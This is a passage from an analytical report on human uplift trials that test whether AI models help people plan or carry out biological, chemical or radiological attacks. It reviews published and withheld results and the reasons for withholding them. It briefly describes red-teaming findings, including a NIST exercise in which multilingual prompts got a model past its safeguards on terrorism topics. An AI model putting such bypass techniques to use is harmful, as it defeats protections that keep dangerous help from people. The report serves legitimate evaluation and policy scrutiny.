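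They concentrated on the DNA-assembly task, where the AI group had done slightly worse than the control group. Before starting the lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and a suitable way to join them. They could make both decisions at a computer, and a model with enough context should have been able to help. In the original coding, 60 of the 77 people with AI requested materials, and 56 of those requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to make the correct products, so on those figures 44 people failed at the bench despite starting with the right materials.

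However, many of the 56 had requested other pieces along with the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore checked the notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt. They found that 27 of the 60 had used a wrong combination, including the four the original team had already counted as wrong. Another four had the right pieces but used an unsuitable method. That left 29 people with an approach that could have worked. Counting only those 29 raises the success rate at the hands-on stage from 21 percent (12 of 56) to 41 percent (12 of 29).

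The null result stands, but the reason for it changes, and so does the forecast for better models. If the other 31 people had received good advice and succeeded at the same 41 percent rate, about 25 of the 77 people with AI (32 percent) would have completed the DNA task, compared with 18 percent of the control group. This estimate is generous, because the people who chose wrongly may also have been less skilled at the bench.

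The 41 percent figure is uncertain, with a 95 percent Wilson interval of 26 to 59 percent, and the counting method probably inflates it. Everyone who succeeded had, by definition, used a workable approach, but someone who began with the right pieces, failed through poor technique and then switched to the wrong ones would count as having chosen wrongly. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem by calling 41 percent the maximum success rate, since nobody can know how the others would have done with the correct approach.

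These counts also cover only the AI group, and explaining why AI made no difference would require the same counts for the control group. If people searching the internet chose the wrong pieces just as often, AI was no better than search at this step. If they chose the right pieces more often, bad advice from the models may have prevented some successes in the AI group. In the original paper, the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, which hints at the first possibility, but that measure turned out to be unreliable.

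Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle poorly written prompts better. They conclude that a new trial could find greater uplift. That prediction is reasonable, but it rests on a comparison of models' answers rather than a trial with people. SecureBio also already had a view on the question, having published a post about the "myth" of the tacit-knowledge barrier. The evidence that bad advice played a large part is strong, at least for the DNA task.

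The analysts almost certainly had privileged access. Hong and colleagues do not list the transcripts and notebooks as public, so these most likely came from the original team. The two groups also knew each other. Hong and colleagues thank Nelly Mak for comments on their manuscript and Jon Sanders, the fourth author of the reanalysis, for help with the trial's design and operation. The reanalysis is therefore a check by informed colleagues. An outsider could confirm the original statistics by rerunning the published code, but would have needed the notebooks to find out which pieces of DNA people used.

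## What do companies and government institutes reveal about their own trials?

Most public information about developers' own misuse trials comes from one company, Anthropic, which usually gives each trial about a page in a long system card. The page reports a few averages and briefly describes the method, so readers have to judge how strong a conclusion those averages support.

### Eight people in a laboratory

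In 2024 Anthropic ran a wet-lab trial in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and the rest with only the internet. The company saw no evidence of uplift. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) covers the trial in one paragraph and doesn't give success rates or group sizes.

All the participants did surprisingly well, including those without Claude, which left little room for AI to improve their results. The trial was also too small to detect much. If four people had Claude and four did not, a pass-or-fail result on a task would have been statistically significant only if all four with Claude passed and all four without it failed.

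Anthropic accepts that its pilot is weak evidence about uplift, but takes the good results as a sign that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many people think. However, the pilot's procedures were easy. Through the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic co-sponsored a follow-up wet-lab trial by Hong and colleagues, in which very few people finished the harder core sequence.

### The Claude Opus 4 planning trial

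Before releasing Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, Anthropic tested whether the models helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The average score was 25 percent for the control group, 42 percent for people with Sonnet 4 and 63 percent for people with Opus 4. Anthropic reports the uplift as 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure, an error serious enough to stop the plan from working.

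The account of this trial in the system card is one of the fuller ones, and it still leaves out much of what a reader would need to judge the result:

| | What Anthropic reports | What a reader cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 8 to 10 people per group | The exact numbers, and whether anyone dropped out |
| Participants | Contractors from the firms SepalAI and Mercor, described elsewhere in the card as novices | Their education, and whether Anthropic assigned them to groups at random |
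| Time allowed | Up to two days | How many hours people worked |
| Control group's tools | Basic internet resources | Whether these included search pages with AI summaries |
| Grading | The consultancy Deloitte graded plans with a detailed rubric | The rubric, the highest possible score, and whether graders knew who had used Claude |
| Spread of scores | ±13 points for the control and Opus 4 groups, ±11 for Sonnet 4 | What the ± figures measure |
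| Result that would change the decision | Uplift of up to 2.8 times is acceptable, and 5 times or more adds significant risk | How Anthropic chose these limits, and what it does with a result between them |

The missing definition of "±" matters most for the statistics. The figure could be a standard deviation, which describes how much individual scores vary, a standard error, which describes how uncertain the average is, or half the width of a 95 percent confidence interval. The following 95 percent intervals for Opus 4's uplift assume nine people per group and use the same logarithmic approximation as the invented trial at the start of this report. The interval runs from about 1.8 to 3.6 times if the figures are standard deviations, 1.4 to 4.4 if they are half-widths, and 0.8 to 7.6 if they are standard errors.

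So the trial either shows clear uplift or is compatible with no uplift, depending on what an undefined symbol means. Vaccaro and colleagues describe the Sonnet 4 result as not statistically significant. That would be surprising if the figures were standard deviations, because a gap of 17 points with nine people per group would then have a P value of about 0.01. But under all three readings of the symbol, the interval for Opus 4 includes 2.8, the upper limit of what Anthropic considered acceptable, so a trial of this size could not show whether the model was above or below that limit.

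The higher limit, a fivefold increase, may have been impossible to reach in this trial. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, published by the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) point out that five times the control score of 25 percent is 125 percent. If scores stop at 100 percent, the largest uplift the trial could have recorded was four times. Anthropic also gives the higher limit as a "raw uplift" of 0.8 without defining the term. Ho and Berg guess that it means the gain divided by the score with AI. That formula gives exactly 0.8 for a fivefold increase, so the guess fits, but the second criterion would then only restate the first. If the term instead means a gain of 80 percentage points, the AI group would have had to score 105 percent.

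Because the control group scored 25 percent, the Opus 4 group could not have crossed the limit for significant added risk unless the rubric allowed scores above 100 percent. The lower limit, however, corresponded to a score of 70 percent, seven points above what the Opus 4 group achieved.

### How Opus 4 got stronger safeguards

Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. At the time, the third level, ASL-3, applied to models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain CBRN weapons. Opus 4's 2.53-fold uplift was within the range Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company judged it too close to the limit to rule out needing ASL-3. It released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards and Sonnet 4 without them.

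The safeguards included classifiers for a narrow range of weapons-related content and more than 100 security controls to make the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, harder to steal. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes these measures as a precaution and acknowledges that the company had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed this level of protection.

The trial alone was probably not decisive. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had decided to prepare the measures while its latest model was still Claude Sonnet 3.7, because it expected later models to need them. Some other tests of Opus 4 gave cause for concern. Expert testers saw substantially increased risk in parts of acquiring a weapon. On one of two long virology tasks that the model did by itself, it scored 0.83, above the 0.80 threshold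 that Anthropic treated as a sign that ASL-3 was needed. On the other it scored 0.72, below that threshold but above the lower one. It did better than human experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of the 27 that would have caused alarm.

Sonnet 4 is the closest thing to a test of how a lower uplift result would have affected the choice of safeguards. It gave less uplift than Opus 4 in the human trial and kept the ordinary safeguards, but it also did worse on the two virology tasks and with the expert testers. Because these other results mostly agreed with the trial for each model, outsiders can't tell how much the trial contributed to the choice.

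Anthropic chose a costly precaution even though its own published limits would have allowed it to call the result acceptable. This is some evidence against the suspicion that companies publish only the trials that help them release a model. The limits also did not settle the decision, so someone who knew them and saw a result of 2.53 would have predicted the wrong outcome. Ho and Berg think the decision was largely justified, although they don't regard the company's tests as strong evidence that AI can enable amateurs to build biological weapons.

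### Trials with trained biologists

The next trial that Anthropic reported in detail, in the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, involved people with much more training. Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level expertise to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and Deloitte designed the trial and the scoring. People with Opus 4.5 scored 0.668 on average, 1.97 times the score of an internet-only control group. Their protocols contained an average of 5.8 critical failures out of a possible 18.

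Anthropic preregistered two results that it would treat as an important signal of growing capability: an uplift of more than 2 times and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures. Opus 4.5 narrowly missed the first. The reported ratio implies a control score of about 0.34, so doubling it would have taken an average of about 0.68, one percentage point above the AI group's average. In a group of ten, one participant scoring slightly more than ten percentage points higher would have pushed the uplift past the threshold.

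Readers of the Opus 4.5 card could not easily do this calculation, because the written account of the trial gives no sample size. Anthropic gave it in the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which lists 10 people with Opus 4.5 and 11 in the control group. The later card also reports an average of 5.6 critical failures with Opus 4.5, compared with 5.8 in the earlier card, and does not explain the change.

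For Mythos Preview, Anthropic repeated the exercise with biologists who had no weapons or defence background. Everyone had 16 hours of working time, spread over a different number of days in different trials. Results from the two cards, with earlier Opus 4 results that Anthropic included for comparison, look like this:

| Model | People with AI | People in control group | Period allowed | Average critical failures with AI |
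|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Not given | Not given | 2 days | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 11 | 4 days | 5.8 (later 5.6) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6 | 3 days | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 6 | 3 days | 4.3 |

The Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview groups shared one control group of six. People with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than that control group, but none wrote a complete one, and the best still had two critical failures. Comparing models across the table is risky because the groups had different amounts of time, as Anthropic acknowledges. People with Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than people with the older Opus 4.5, which may be partly because they had one day less.

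Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 critical failures would have counted as notable under the limit of 4.5 that Anthropic had preregistered for Opus 4.5, but by then the company had lowered the limit to 1.8. Anthropic had warned in the Opus 4.5 card that it might revise its limits, and it had a reasonable argument for a stricter test of danger, since one critical failure is probably enough to ruin a protocol. A difference of 0.2 failures in a group of 12 also means little. But a preregistered limit is supposed to prevent researchers from choosing the standard after they have seen the result, and the Mythos Preview card does not mention preregistration or explain why the limit changed.

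The purpose of the trial also changed. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic used it as part of the evidence on whether the model could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic used it to assess help with known biological weapons, a lower level of concern under a revised policy. Crossing the old limit would therefore have meant something different under the new policy. Anthropic concluded in both cards that the model had not reached the higher level of concern, so a reader who compared only those conclusions would miss these changes.

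Anthropic also asked ten PhD-level biologists to develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos Preview, again in up to 16 hours. Expert graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. The company calls this an uplift trial but describes no group that worked without AI. The graders had to estimate how much the model had contributed, so the trial did not measure uplift directly.

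The trials in both cards used an earlier version of the model with its safeguards removed. Anthropic explains that human trials take longer than automated tests, and that the earlier versions did about as well on the automated tests as the released models. Using an earlier version is a practical solution to the delays that affect academic trials, but it assumes that versions with similar test scores are equally useful to people.

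### The later cards of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers with access to it without safeguards. Being less sure of a conclusion would normally be a reason to collect more evidence from human trials.

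The September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 has less of that evidence. Anthropic says in the card that it may omit uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because such trials are unlikely to change its risk assessment. The human tests in the card are mainly expert ratings and a planning exercise, and it describes no comparison between people with and without AI.

For the ratings, specialists worked with the model and scored its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2, for saving an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Such ratings can reveal what a model does badly, but an expert who has seen the model's answers can no longer show how they would have done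 without them.

The planning exercise paired five biologists with people skilled in using AI and gave them 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease. The two teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher than the other three, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Anthropic agrees with the organisers that AI largely made up for the generalists' lack of expertise. But no teams worked without AI, so the gap between specialists and generalists might have been small to begin with. Seven of the nine participants rated the task impossible without the model, but their opinion can't substitute for a control group.

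MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 card, finds that Anthropic's conclusion depends mostly on weaknesses that human testers saw in the model's judgement, ideas and technical advice. Those observations may well be accurate, but they come from a few people whom outsiders cannot question.

Anthropic's reason for omitting trials makes sense for its own decisions. It already treats these models as potentially able to help with known weapons and applies the matching safeguards, so a trial confirming that ability would change little. But the public can end up with less experimental evidence as models become more capable. When a company skips a trial because the result seems predictable, there is also no unpublished study for anyone to find later. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* announces a newer model with its own system card, so the September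 card may not reflect the company's current practice.

### Other developers

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, checked whether seven companies had disclosed a human uplift trial. It found one, Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4, and recorded none for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI.

That count probably covers only recent models, because OpenAI had published its GPT-4 trial in 2024. Ho and Berg, who reviewed eight developers a month earlier, likewise found that only Anthropic explicitly claimed to have run such a trial on its current models. They describe what the others reported by mid-2025:

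- OpenAI reported four biological risk evaluations for its o3 and o4-mini models, compared with ten for Claude Opus 4. The section on biological risk was shorter than those for its earlier models o1 and o3-mini.
- Google DeepMind reported five evaluations for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about 80 percent of its biological risk tests were benchmarks.
- Meta mentioned evaluations of Llama 4 for chemical, biological and other weapons, with almost no detail.
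- xAI had written in a draft policy that it had considered four biological tests, but it had not revealed whether it used them.
- DeepSeek, Alibaba and the French company Mistral had released no information about biological risk evaluations.

Meta's card refers to uplift testing of Llama 4 but gives no results or number of participants, and reviewers reached three different conclusions about what Meta had done. The Future of Life Institute recorded no trial for Meta. Ho and Berg could tell only that the work had included red teaming, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model. In the mid-2026 search for biology trials described earlier, the card counted as evidence that Meta had run a trial with novices.

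That search also partly updates the Future of Life Institute's count. The search covered the system cards of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and found results from controlled human trials only for Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's was still the one from 2024. For GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the search listed only tests of what the models could do by themselves. The count for recent models therefore still appears to be one company in seven, though Anthropic has reported several more trials since the institute's count.

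The update is uncertain because the search did not cover xAI or Zhipu AI and left out a text-based trial of Meta's older Llama 3 that Ho and Berg mention. The clearest change since July 2025 is that Amazon, which is not one of the seven companies, published its trial a year later.

### Results that governments hold

Since February 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. The agency gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, to protect sensitive nuclear information. Anthropic does not publish the results, and outsiders cannot tell whether any of the tests compared people using AI with people working without it.

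No published result shows whether Anthropic's models give the kind of radiological uplift that Amazon found in its own model.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, examined Claude Opus 4.5 for biological risks over one week. Anthropic describes the questions the center asked but doesn't report its findings separately. Anthropic says only that tests by outside groups showed some increase in risk, though not enough to require additional protections.

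The UK AI Security Institute has released more, but in varying detail. The public summary of the cyberattack trial it commissioned from RAND names the models and gives results for each kind of participant. The institute has also run its own human trials, and it summarises some of them in its Frontier AI Trends Report. But Ho and Berg point out that when it published an evaluation of five large language models in May 2024, it did not name them. They would generally trust tests by independent bodies more than tests by developers, but a result for an unnamed model can't help anyone decide whether a particular model is safe.

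### Does safety explain the missing details?

In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic says that it does not publicly disclose some sensitive thresholds and results. It does share its complete assessment with the outside partners who test its models. In its 2025 post on biological risk, the company also called for developers to publish the results of tests for dangerous capabilities.

Ho and Berg accept that information hazards justify some of the secrecy. For example, a detailed rubric for grading a weapons plan could help someone write a better plan. But they doubt this is the full explanation, because developers also omit details that seem harmless, such as the range of possible scores, who took part in red teaming, and how hard the testers tried to get the best performance out of a model. They argue that developers have an incentive to test too little or to understate what they find, since alarming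 results create extra work and delay.

Later publications support the first part of this argument. Anthropic eventually gave the sample sizes for its Opus 4.5 trial, and it disclosed that the rubric for Mythos Preview had 96 points and 18 possible critical failures. If those details were safe to publish in 2026, the equivalent facts about the Opus 4 trial were probably safe to publish a year earlier.

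Amazon disclosed more about its trial. Gupta and colleagues give the minimum and maximum education participants could have. They explain that some teams planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second, while others had the model from the start or never had it. Specialists who did not know which group had written a plan then rated the accuracy and completeness of each stage on an 11-point scale and estimated its chance of success from 0 to 100 percent. These details help readers understand what a score means without revealing how to build a weapon.

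The claim about incentives is harder to test. If Anthropic had wanted to hide alarming results, it could have left the Opus 4 trial out of its card, but it published the trial alongside a decision to add safeguards. Short accounts could also result from haste before a release, or from a belief that few people will read the details. Ho and Berg themselves note that Anthropic's coverage of biological risk grew from several paragraphs in the Claude 3 card to more than ten pages in the Claude 4 card. Much of the criticism here concerns Anthropic because it has published enough for readers to find odd thresholds and undefined symbols, which they can't do when a company discloses nothing.

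Even the more open accounts omit important details. Gupta and colleagues do not name the model they tested, though they cite a finding that no developer's model report met a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Anthropic names its models but leaves out much of the method. Readers therefore can't compare the two companies' results to learn whether Claude or Amazon's model gives novices more help.

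## Why are results withheld?

Paskov and colleagues give one explanation, "proprietary or security concerns", for all three studies they expect to stay unpublished. The two concerns can lead to different results being withheld. An evaluator who fears helping attackers has most reason to withhold a detailed finding of large uplift, while a company protecting an unreleased product may withhold any result. Ordinary academic neglect, by contrast, tends to leave trials that found no effect unpublished.

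### What a full report could give an attacker

Detailed results from an uplift trial can show someone who wants to use AI for a dangerous project which tasks AI helps with, which model helps most and where novices fail, without that person having to pay for the tests.

Suppose a project has five stages, and novices using the best model succeed at them 90, 80, 80, 70 and 10 percent of the time. If success at each stage is independent of the others, about 4 percent of novices will finish. Someone who saw only that figure would know that the project was hard, but with the breakdown they would also know to hire a specialist for the last stage. A specialist who succeeded 70 percent of the time would raise the chance of finishing to 28 percent. Hiring someone who never failed at the fourth stage would raise it only to about 6 percent.

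Attackers could find the weak stage by trial and error, but that would take time and money and give the authorities more chances to notice them. They could also learn from a trial's chat transcripts which wordings got a model to answer after it had first refused.

Null results can also be hazardous to publish. The later analysis of the wet-lab trial's notebooks showed which decisions had caused participants to fail. Publishing a similar analysis of a real weapons task would give attackers a list of problems to fix.

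*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, extends the concern to "attention hazards". These arise when publicity draws people to a danger they might otherwise have overlooked, even if every fact in the report was already public.

Publication is also irreversible, whereas a team that withholds a result can still publish it later. When several teams have the same finding, the least cautious team determines whether it becomes public. If ten teams each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous result safe to release, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is about 65 percent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. A team that knows others have withheld a result therefore has some reason to do the same, even if its own judgement favours publishing.

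### How much an effect size gives away

Most of the danger in the five-stage example comes from the breakdown by stage. An overall effect size is rarely as risky to publish. Anthropic's figure of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4, for example, doesn't show which parts of people's plans improved or what they asked the model. An attacker might conclude from it that the model is worth trying, but could learn that by using the model. The number of participants and the confidence interval reveal even less. The 2011–12 dispute over two bird flu experiments centered on much the same distinction between a finding and the methods behind it.

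Some results, however, could help people who want to misuse AI. A table of effect sizes for several named models would show them which model to choose. This would be especially risky if the most helpful model were free to download, because its developer could not recall it or add safeguards to copies people already had. Separate figures for different weapons would show which ones AI had helped with most. Evaluators can reduce these risks without withholding the whole result by leaving the models unnamed, as RAND and Amazon did, but this also makes the results less useful to legitimate readers.

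McCaslin and colleagues similarly mark several of their reporting criteria as especially likely to create hazards, and advise developers to give those details to an independent body instead of the public. They add that details outside this list could also prove sensitive.

Secrecy also creates security risks. McCaslin and colleagues argue that governments and other outsiders need test results to avoid being too cautious or not cautious enough, and that early warning gives them time to prepare defences. If results are withheld, a capable attacker can still experiment with the model privately, but a public health agency may not know that it has anything to prepare for.

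Security is a strong reason to withhold transcripts, breakdowns by stage and some comparisons between models. It is a weak reason to withhold a trial's size, its overall effect and the uncertainty around that effect, unless publishing the main result would itself reveal an unusually easy route to serious harm.

### Classified work

Researchers who work for a government may not get to decide whether their results are published. In the United States, officials can classify information that the government owns or controls, including work by contractors, if they judge that its release could damage national security. The researchers then can't publish it until someone with the authority declassifies it, even if they think it is harmless. Separate, stricter rules cover information about nuclear weapons. This helps explain why even Anthropic sees so little of the National Nuclear Security Administration's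 results.

Whether a study is classified often depends more on its subject than on its findings. A null result about nuclear weapons can be as sensitive as an alarming one if the study's questions reveal what the government considers important. But a publicly funded study can still be open, as the Los Alamos pilot was despite the laboratory's long history of weapons work.

Government testing of AI already involves agencies that routinely handle classified information. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a US taskforce whose initial members included the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and ten national laboratories. The taskforce's remit covered joint national security risk assessments and red-teaming. If such a group ran uplift trials, it might publish a conclusion without the figures behind it, or publish nothing.

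### Commercial reasons

A contractor who runs a trial for a developer often signs a confidentiality agreement before anyone knows the result. On its own, the agreement would hide reassuring and alarming findings alike, but the developer can waive it after seeing the result, so the findings that become public may be the ones the developer likes. Paskov and colleagues report one interviewee's view that researchers can protect their right to publish by contract, but caution that this depends on the researchers' bargaining power.

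A full report on a trial of an unreleased model could also expose the developer's plans or how its safeguards work. In 2025, according to the news site CyberScoop, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute internal policy guidance, prototypes of unreleased safeguards, and models without guardrails. The institute used them for red teaming, not for an uplift trial, but the results of a trial with that kind of access would interest both competitors and attackers.

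The developer may also change or abandon the model because of what the trial found. It can then fairly say that the result describes a product nobody will use. But the models a developer changes or abandons are likely to include those with the worst results. Amazon could have used this excuse to withhold its radiological finding, but it published the finding anyway.

Developers may also withhold results because of legal risk. If someone used a model in an attack, victims could sue the developer and cite an internal trial showing large uplift as evidence that it had known of the danger. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company not to publish such a trial, or not to run it. Yet a developer that had published the result and strengthened its safeguards would probably look better in court than one that had withheld it. Outsiders can't tell how often such advice determines whether trials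 are run or published.

A company may withhold either a large effect or a null result to protect its reputation. A large effect is bad publicity for a company that has called its product safe, but less so for one that presents itself as candid about risk and can announce new safeguards on the same day. A null result may also embarrass a company if the trial was badly designed.

### Merck and the Vioxx trials

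Medicine has a documented case of a company treating unwelcome safety data this way. The US drug company Merck introduced the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) in 1999 and withdrew it in September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Merck had also tested the drug in people with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment. In *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease*, Psaty and Kronmal (2008) used documents from lawsuits to compare what the company knew about deaths in two of these trials with what it told others.

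In April 2001 a Merck statistician combined the two trials. Of the 1,069 people assigned to rofecoxib, 34 had died, compared with 12 of the 1,078 assigned to placebo. Adjusted for age and sex, the death rate was about three times as high on rofecoxib (95 percent confidence interval 1.55 to 5.77).

In July Merck gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) different totals, 29 deaths on rofecoxib and 17 on placebo. It had changed how it counted deaths. For one trial it included deaths up to three months after the trial ended, which added one death on the drug and five on placebo. For the other it apparently left out anyone who died more than 14 days after stopping treatment, which removed six deaths on the drug and none on placebo. Together, these choices lowered the ratio of the raw death rates from 2.9 to 1.7.

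Even so, the FDA noticed an excess of deaths in the trial that had finished. In December it asked whether the people overseeing participants' safety in the trial still under way knew about it. Merck replied that the differences were probably due to chance. It had not informed the local ethics boards, and the trial had no safety monitoring board. The trial continued for about two more years, during which another 20 people died on rofecoxib and 12 on placebo.

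The FDA did not receive the combined figures on the original basis until 2003. Journal articles about the trials appeared in 2004 and 2005. Both reported the numbers of deaths without a statistical test of the difference, and both described the drug as well tolerated.

Kronmal saw the documents because he had worked for a lawyer suing Merck. The company said the charges were "false, misleading or lack context" (American Medical News, 2008) and disputed that it had held back mortality data. The documents show what Merck calculated and when, but not why it chose one way of counting over another. Psaty and Kronmal point to any sponsor's financial interest in its product.

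The legal outcome does not settle the question of motive, because the criminal charge was not about hidden trial data. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp*, Merck agreed to plead guilty to a misdemeanour for promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use. It also agreed to pay $628 million to resolve civil allegations, some of which concerned false statements about the drug's heart safety.

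Both Merck trials were published, so counting published and unpublished studies would not have revealed that readers lacked the analysis that made the risk plain. Researchers running uplift trials face similar choices, such as whether to count every participant or only those who attended regularly, and whether to emphasise finished projects or separate steps. The FDA could challenge Merck because it had the number of deaths in each group, but readers of a one-line summary in a system card have no such numbers to question.

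Sometimes whole trials go unpublished. McGauran and colleagues describe a lawsuit in which New York's attorney general accused GlaxoSmithKline of concealing unfavourable results for the antidepressant paroxetine in children. The company had run at least five trials and published one. The others did not show that the drug worked, and they suggested a possible increase in suicidal behaviour or thoughts.

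No one has documented an equivalent case among uplift trials. That is only mild reassurance, since the Merck documents came to light through litigation. The medical cases show what commercial motives can lead companies to do, but they are not evidence that AI developers have done the same. Developers also have different incentives. A drug company hopes to find that its product works, while a developer testing for misuse usually hopes to find no effect, so large uplift is closer to a dangerous side effect than to a successful treatment.

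### Trials that nobody gets round to publishing

Many studies go unpublished without anyone suppressing them. McGauran and colleagues cite a follow-up of research approved by US ethics boards, which found that journals had rejected only six of 124 unpublished studies. In surveys, researchers most often said they had not submitted a paper because the results were negative or they lacked interest, time or other resources. Once a paper reaches a journal, whether its results are positive or negative may matter less. Among 745 manuscripts submitted to *JAMA*, a leading medical journal, the chance of publication did not differ significantly between positive and negative studies.

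Null results from misuse trials may seem more interesting than most, because governments and developers want to know whether a model is dangerous. The wet-lab trial attracted a lot of attention, but it was also large, expensive and the first of its kind, and its team would have found it hard to abandon quietly. People have much less reason to spend time on a student's two-week trial with 20 participants and no clear result.

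Small pilots are also easy to drop because researchers run them to check whether the instructions make sense or the task is too hard, then move on to the main study. A promising pilot may help them win funding for a larger trial and be mentioned in the resulting paper. If the pilot is not promising, there may be no larger trial and no paper. McGauran and colleagues report that studies with more participants are more likely to be published, although the research on this is not entirely consistent.

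Readers can also lose interest in a trial while the researchers are still analysing it. If reviewers ask for results from a newer model, the researchers have to decide whether months of revision are worthwhile. They have the least reason to persist with a null result, because null results go out of date fastest.

McCaslin and colleagues note that AI developers usually write model reports on tight commercial schedules, with staff and outside evaluators under heavy time pressure. A report may therefore omit a sample size only because nobody had time to add it.

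Neglecting to publish results can still cause harm. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* describes an unpublished early trial of a heart drug in which nine people died on the drug and one on placebo. By the article's estimate, drugs of that class probably caused about 50,000 premature deaths a year in the United States during the 1980s.

### Political pressure

Governments may withhold a report because its findings or subject have become awkward. The best-known recent example in AI is a report on an exercise that NIST organised with the non-profit Humane Intelligence. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. For instance, Meta's Llama model shared information about joining terrorist groups when they asked in languages such as Russian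 and Marathi.

NIST never published the finished report. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* relays a *WIRED* account in which several people familiar with the matter said the agency wanted to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said publishing such work had also been very difficult under President Biden. Other explanations in the article include resistance to work on diversity and a shift in government priorities towards weapons of mass destruction. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so the account of political pressure rests on press reports with mostly unnamed sources.

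The exercise tested AI models for flaws and was not an uplift study. It had no control group, and the 139 methods are a count of weaknesses that doesn't measure how much AI improved anyone's performance. The case is relevant only because it shows that a government body can finish a test of AI misuse and not publish the results.

NIST did publish another report from the same research programme. In *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe tests of seven applications on tasks such as planning meals and discussing television series without giving away the plot. Two reports are too few to show that the agency tends to release harmless tests and withhold awkward ones.

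Political pressure on uplift trials may favour different findings. A government promoting AI might dislike evidence of large uplift, while one seeking support for new restrictions might prefer not to publicise a null result. An election could therefore make the same report easier or harder to release.

### Which results each reason is likely to hide

The table shows the most likely effect of each reason. These are inferences from the incentives and from publication bias in medicine, because nobody has compared the findings of published and unpublished uplift trials.

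| Reason for withholding | Results it is likeliest to hide |
|---|---|
| Information hazard | Large uplift, and detailed findings about where people fail |
| Classification | All results on certain subjects, such as nuclear weapons |
| Client confidentiality | Results that the client has no wish to release |
| Unreleased model | Results for models that the developer later changed or abandoned |
| Legal exposure | Large uplift, especially if the developer did little about it |
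| Reputation | Large uplift from a product the company has called safe |
| Lack of interest or time | Null results |
| Abandoned pilot | Small trials with unclear or disappointing results |
| Superseded model | Null results for older models |
| Politics | Results that conflict with the current government's policy |

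## Do the missing studies make the risk look smaller or larger than it is?

Findings of large uplift tend to go unpublished for fear of helping attackers, and null results for lack of interest. The public record could therefore understate or overstate the risk, depending on how likely each kind of result is to be published.

### How a filter changes the record

Suppose researchers complete N misuse trials, and a share p of them find uplift. A trial that finds uplift has a chance a of publication, and a trial that doesn't has a chance b. On average, N × p × a trials that found uplift will appear, along with N × (1 − p) × b others. Dividing one number by the other gives the odds that a published trial shows uplift:

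published odds = [p / (1 − p)] × (a / b) = true odds × a/b

Odds of 1 mean that half the trials found uplift, and odds of 3 mean that three trials found it for every one that did not. The "true odds" are the odds among all completed trials. They do not measure how often AI helps, because a small trial can miss a real effect.

The bias doesn't depend on the number of trials or the general level of secrecy. If a and b both fall by half, half as many results are published, but the published record is no more biased than before. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, prove a more general version, in which the chance of publication can vary with the exact result. Selective publication weights each result by its chance of being published, and only the relative weights affect the bias.

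Suppose ten of 20 trials find uplift. If a security review releases 40 percent of those ten and 90 percent of the rest, 13 trials appear and four of them show uplift. If there is no security review, but journals and publicity favour striking results, so that 90 percent of the trials that found uplift appear and only 40 percent of the rest do, 13 trials again appear and nine show uplift.

| Filter | Chance of publication if uplift found (a) | Chance if not (b) | Published trials with uplift | Other published trials | Share showing uplift |
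|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Security review | 40% | 90% | 4 | 9 | 31% |
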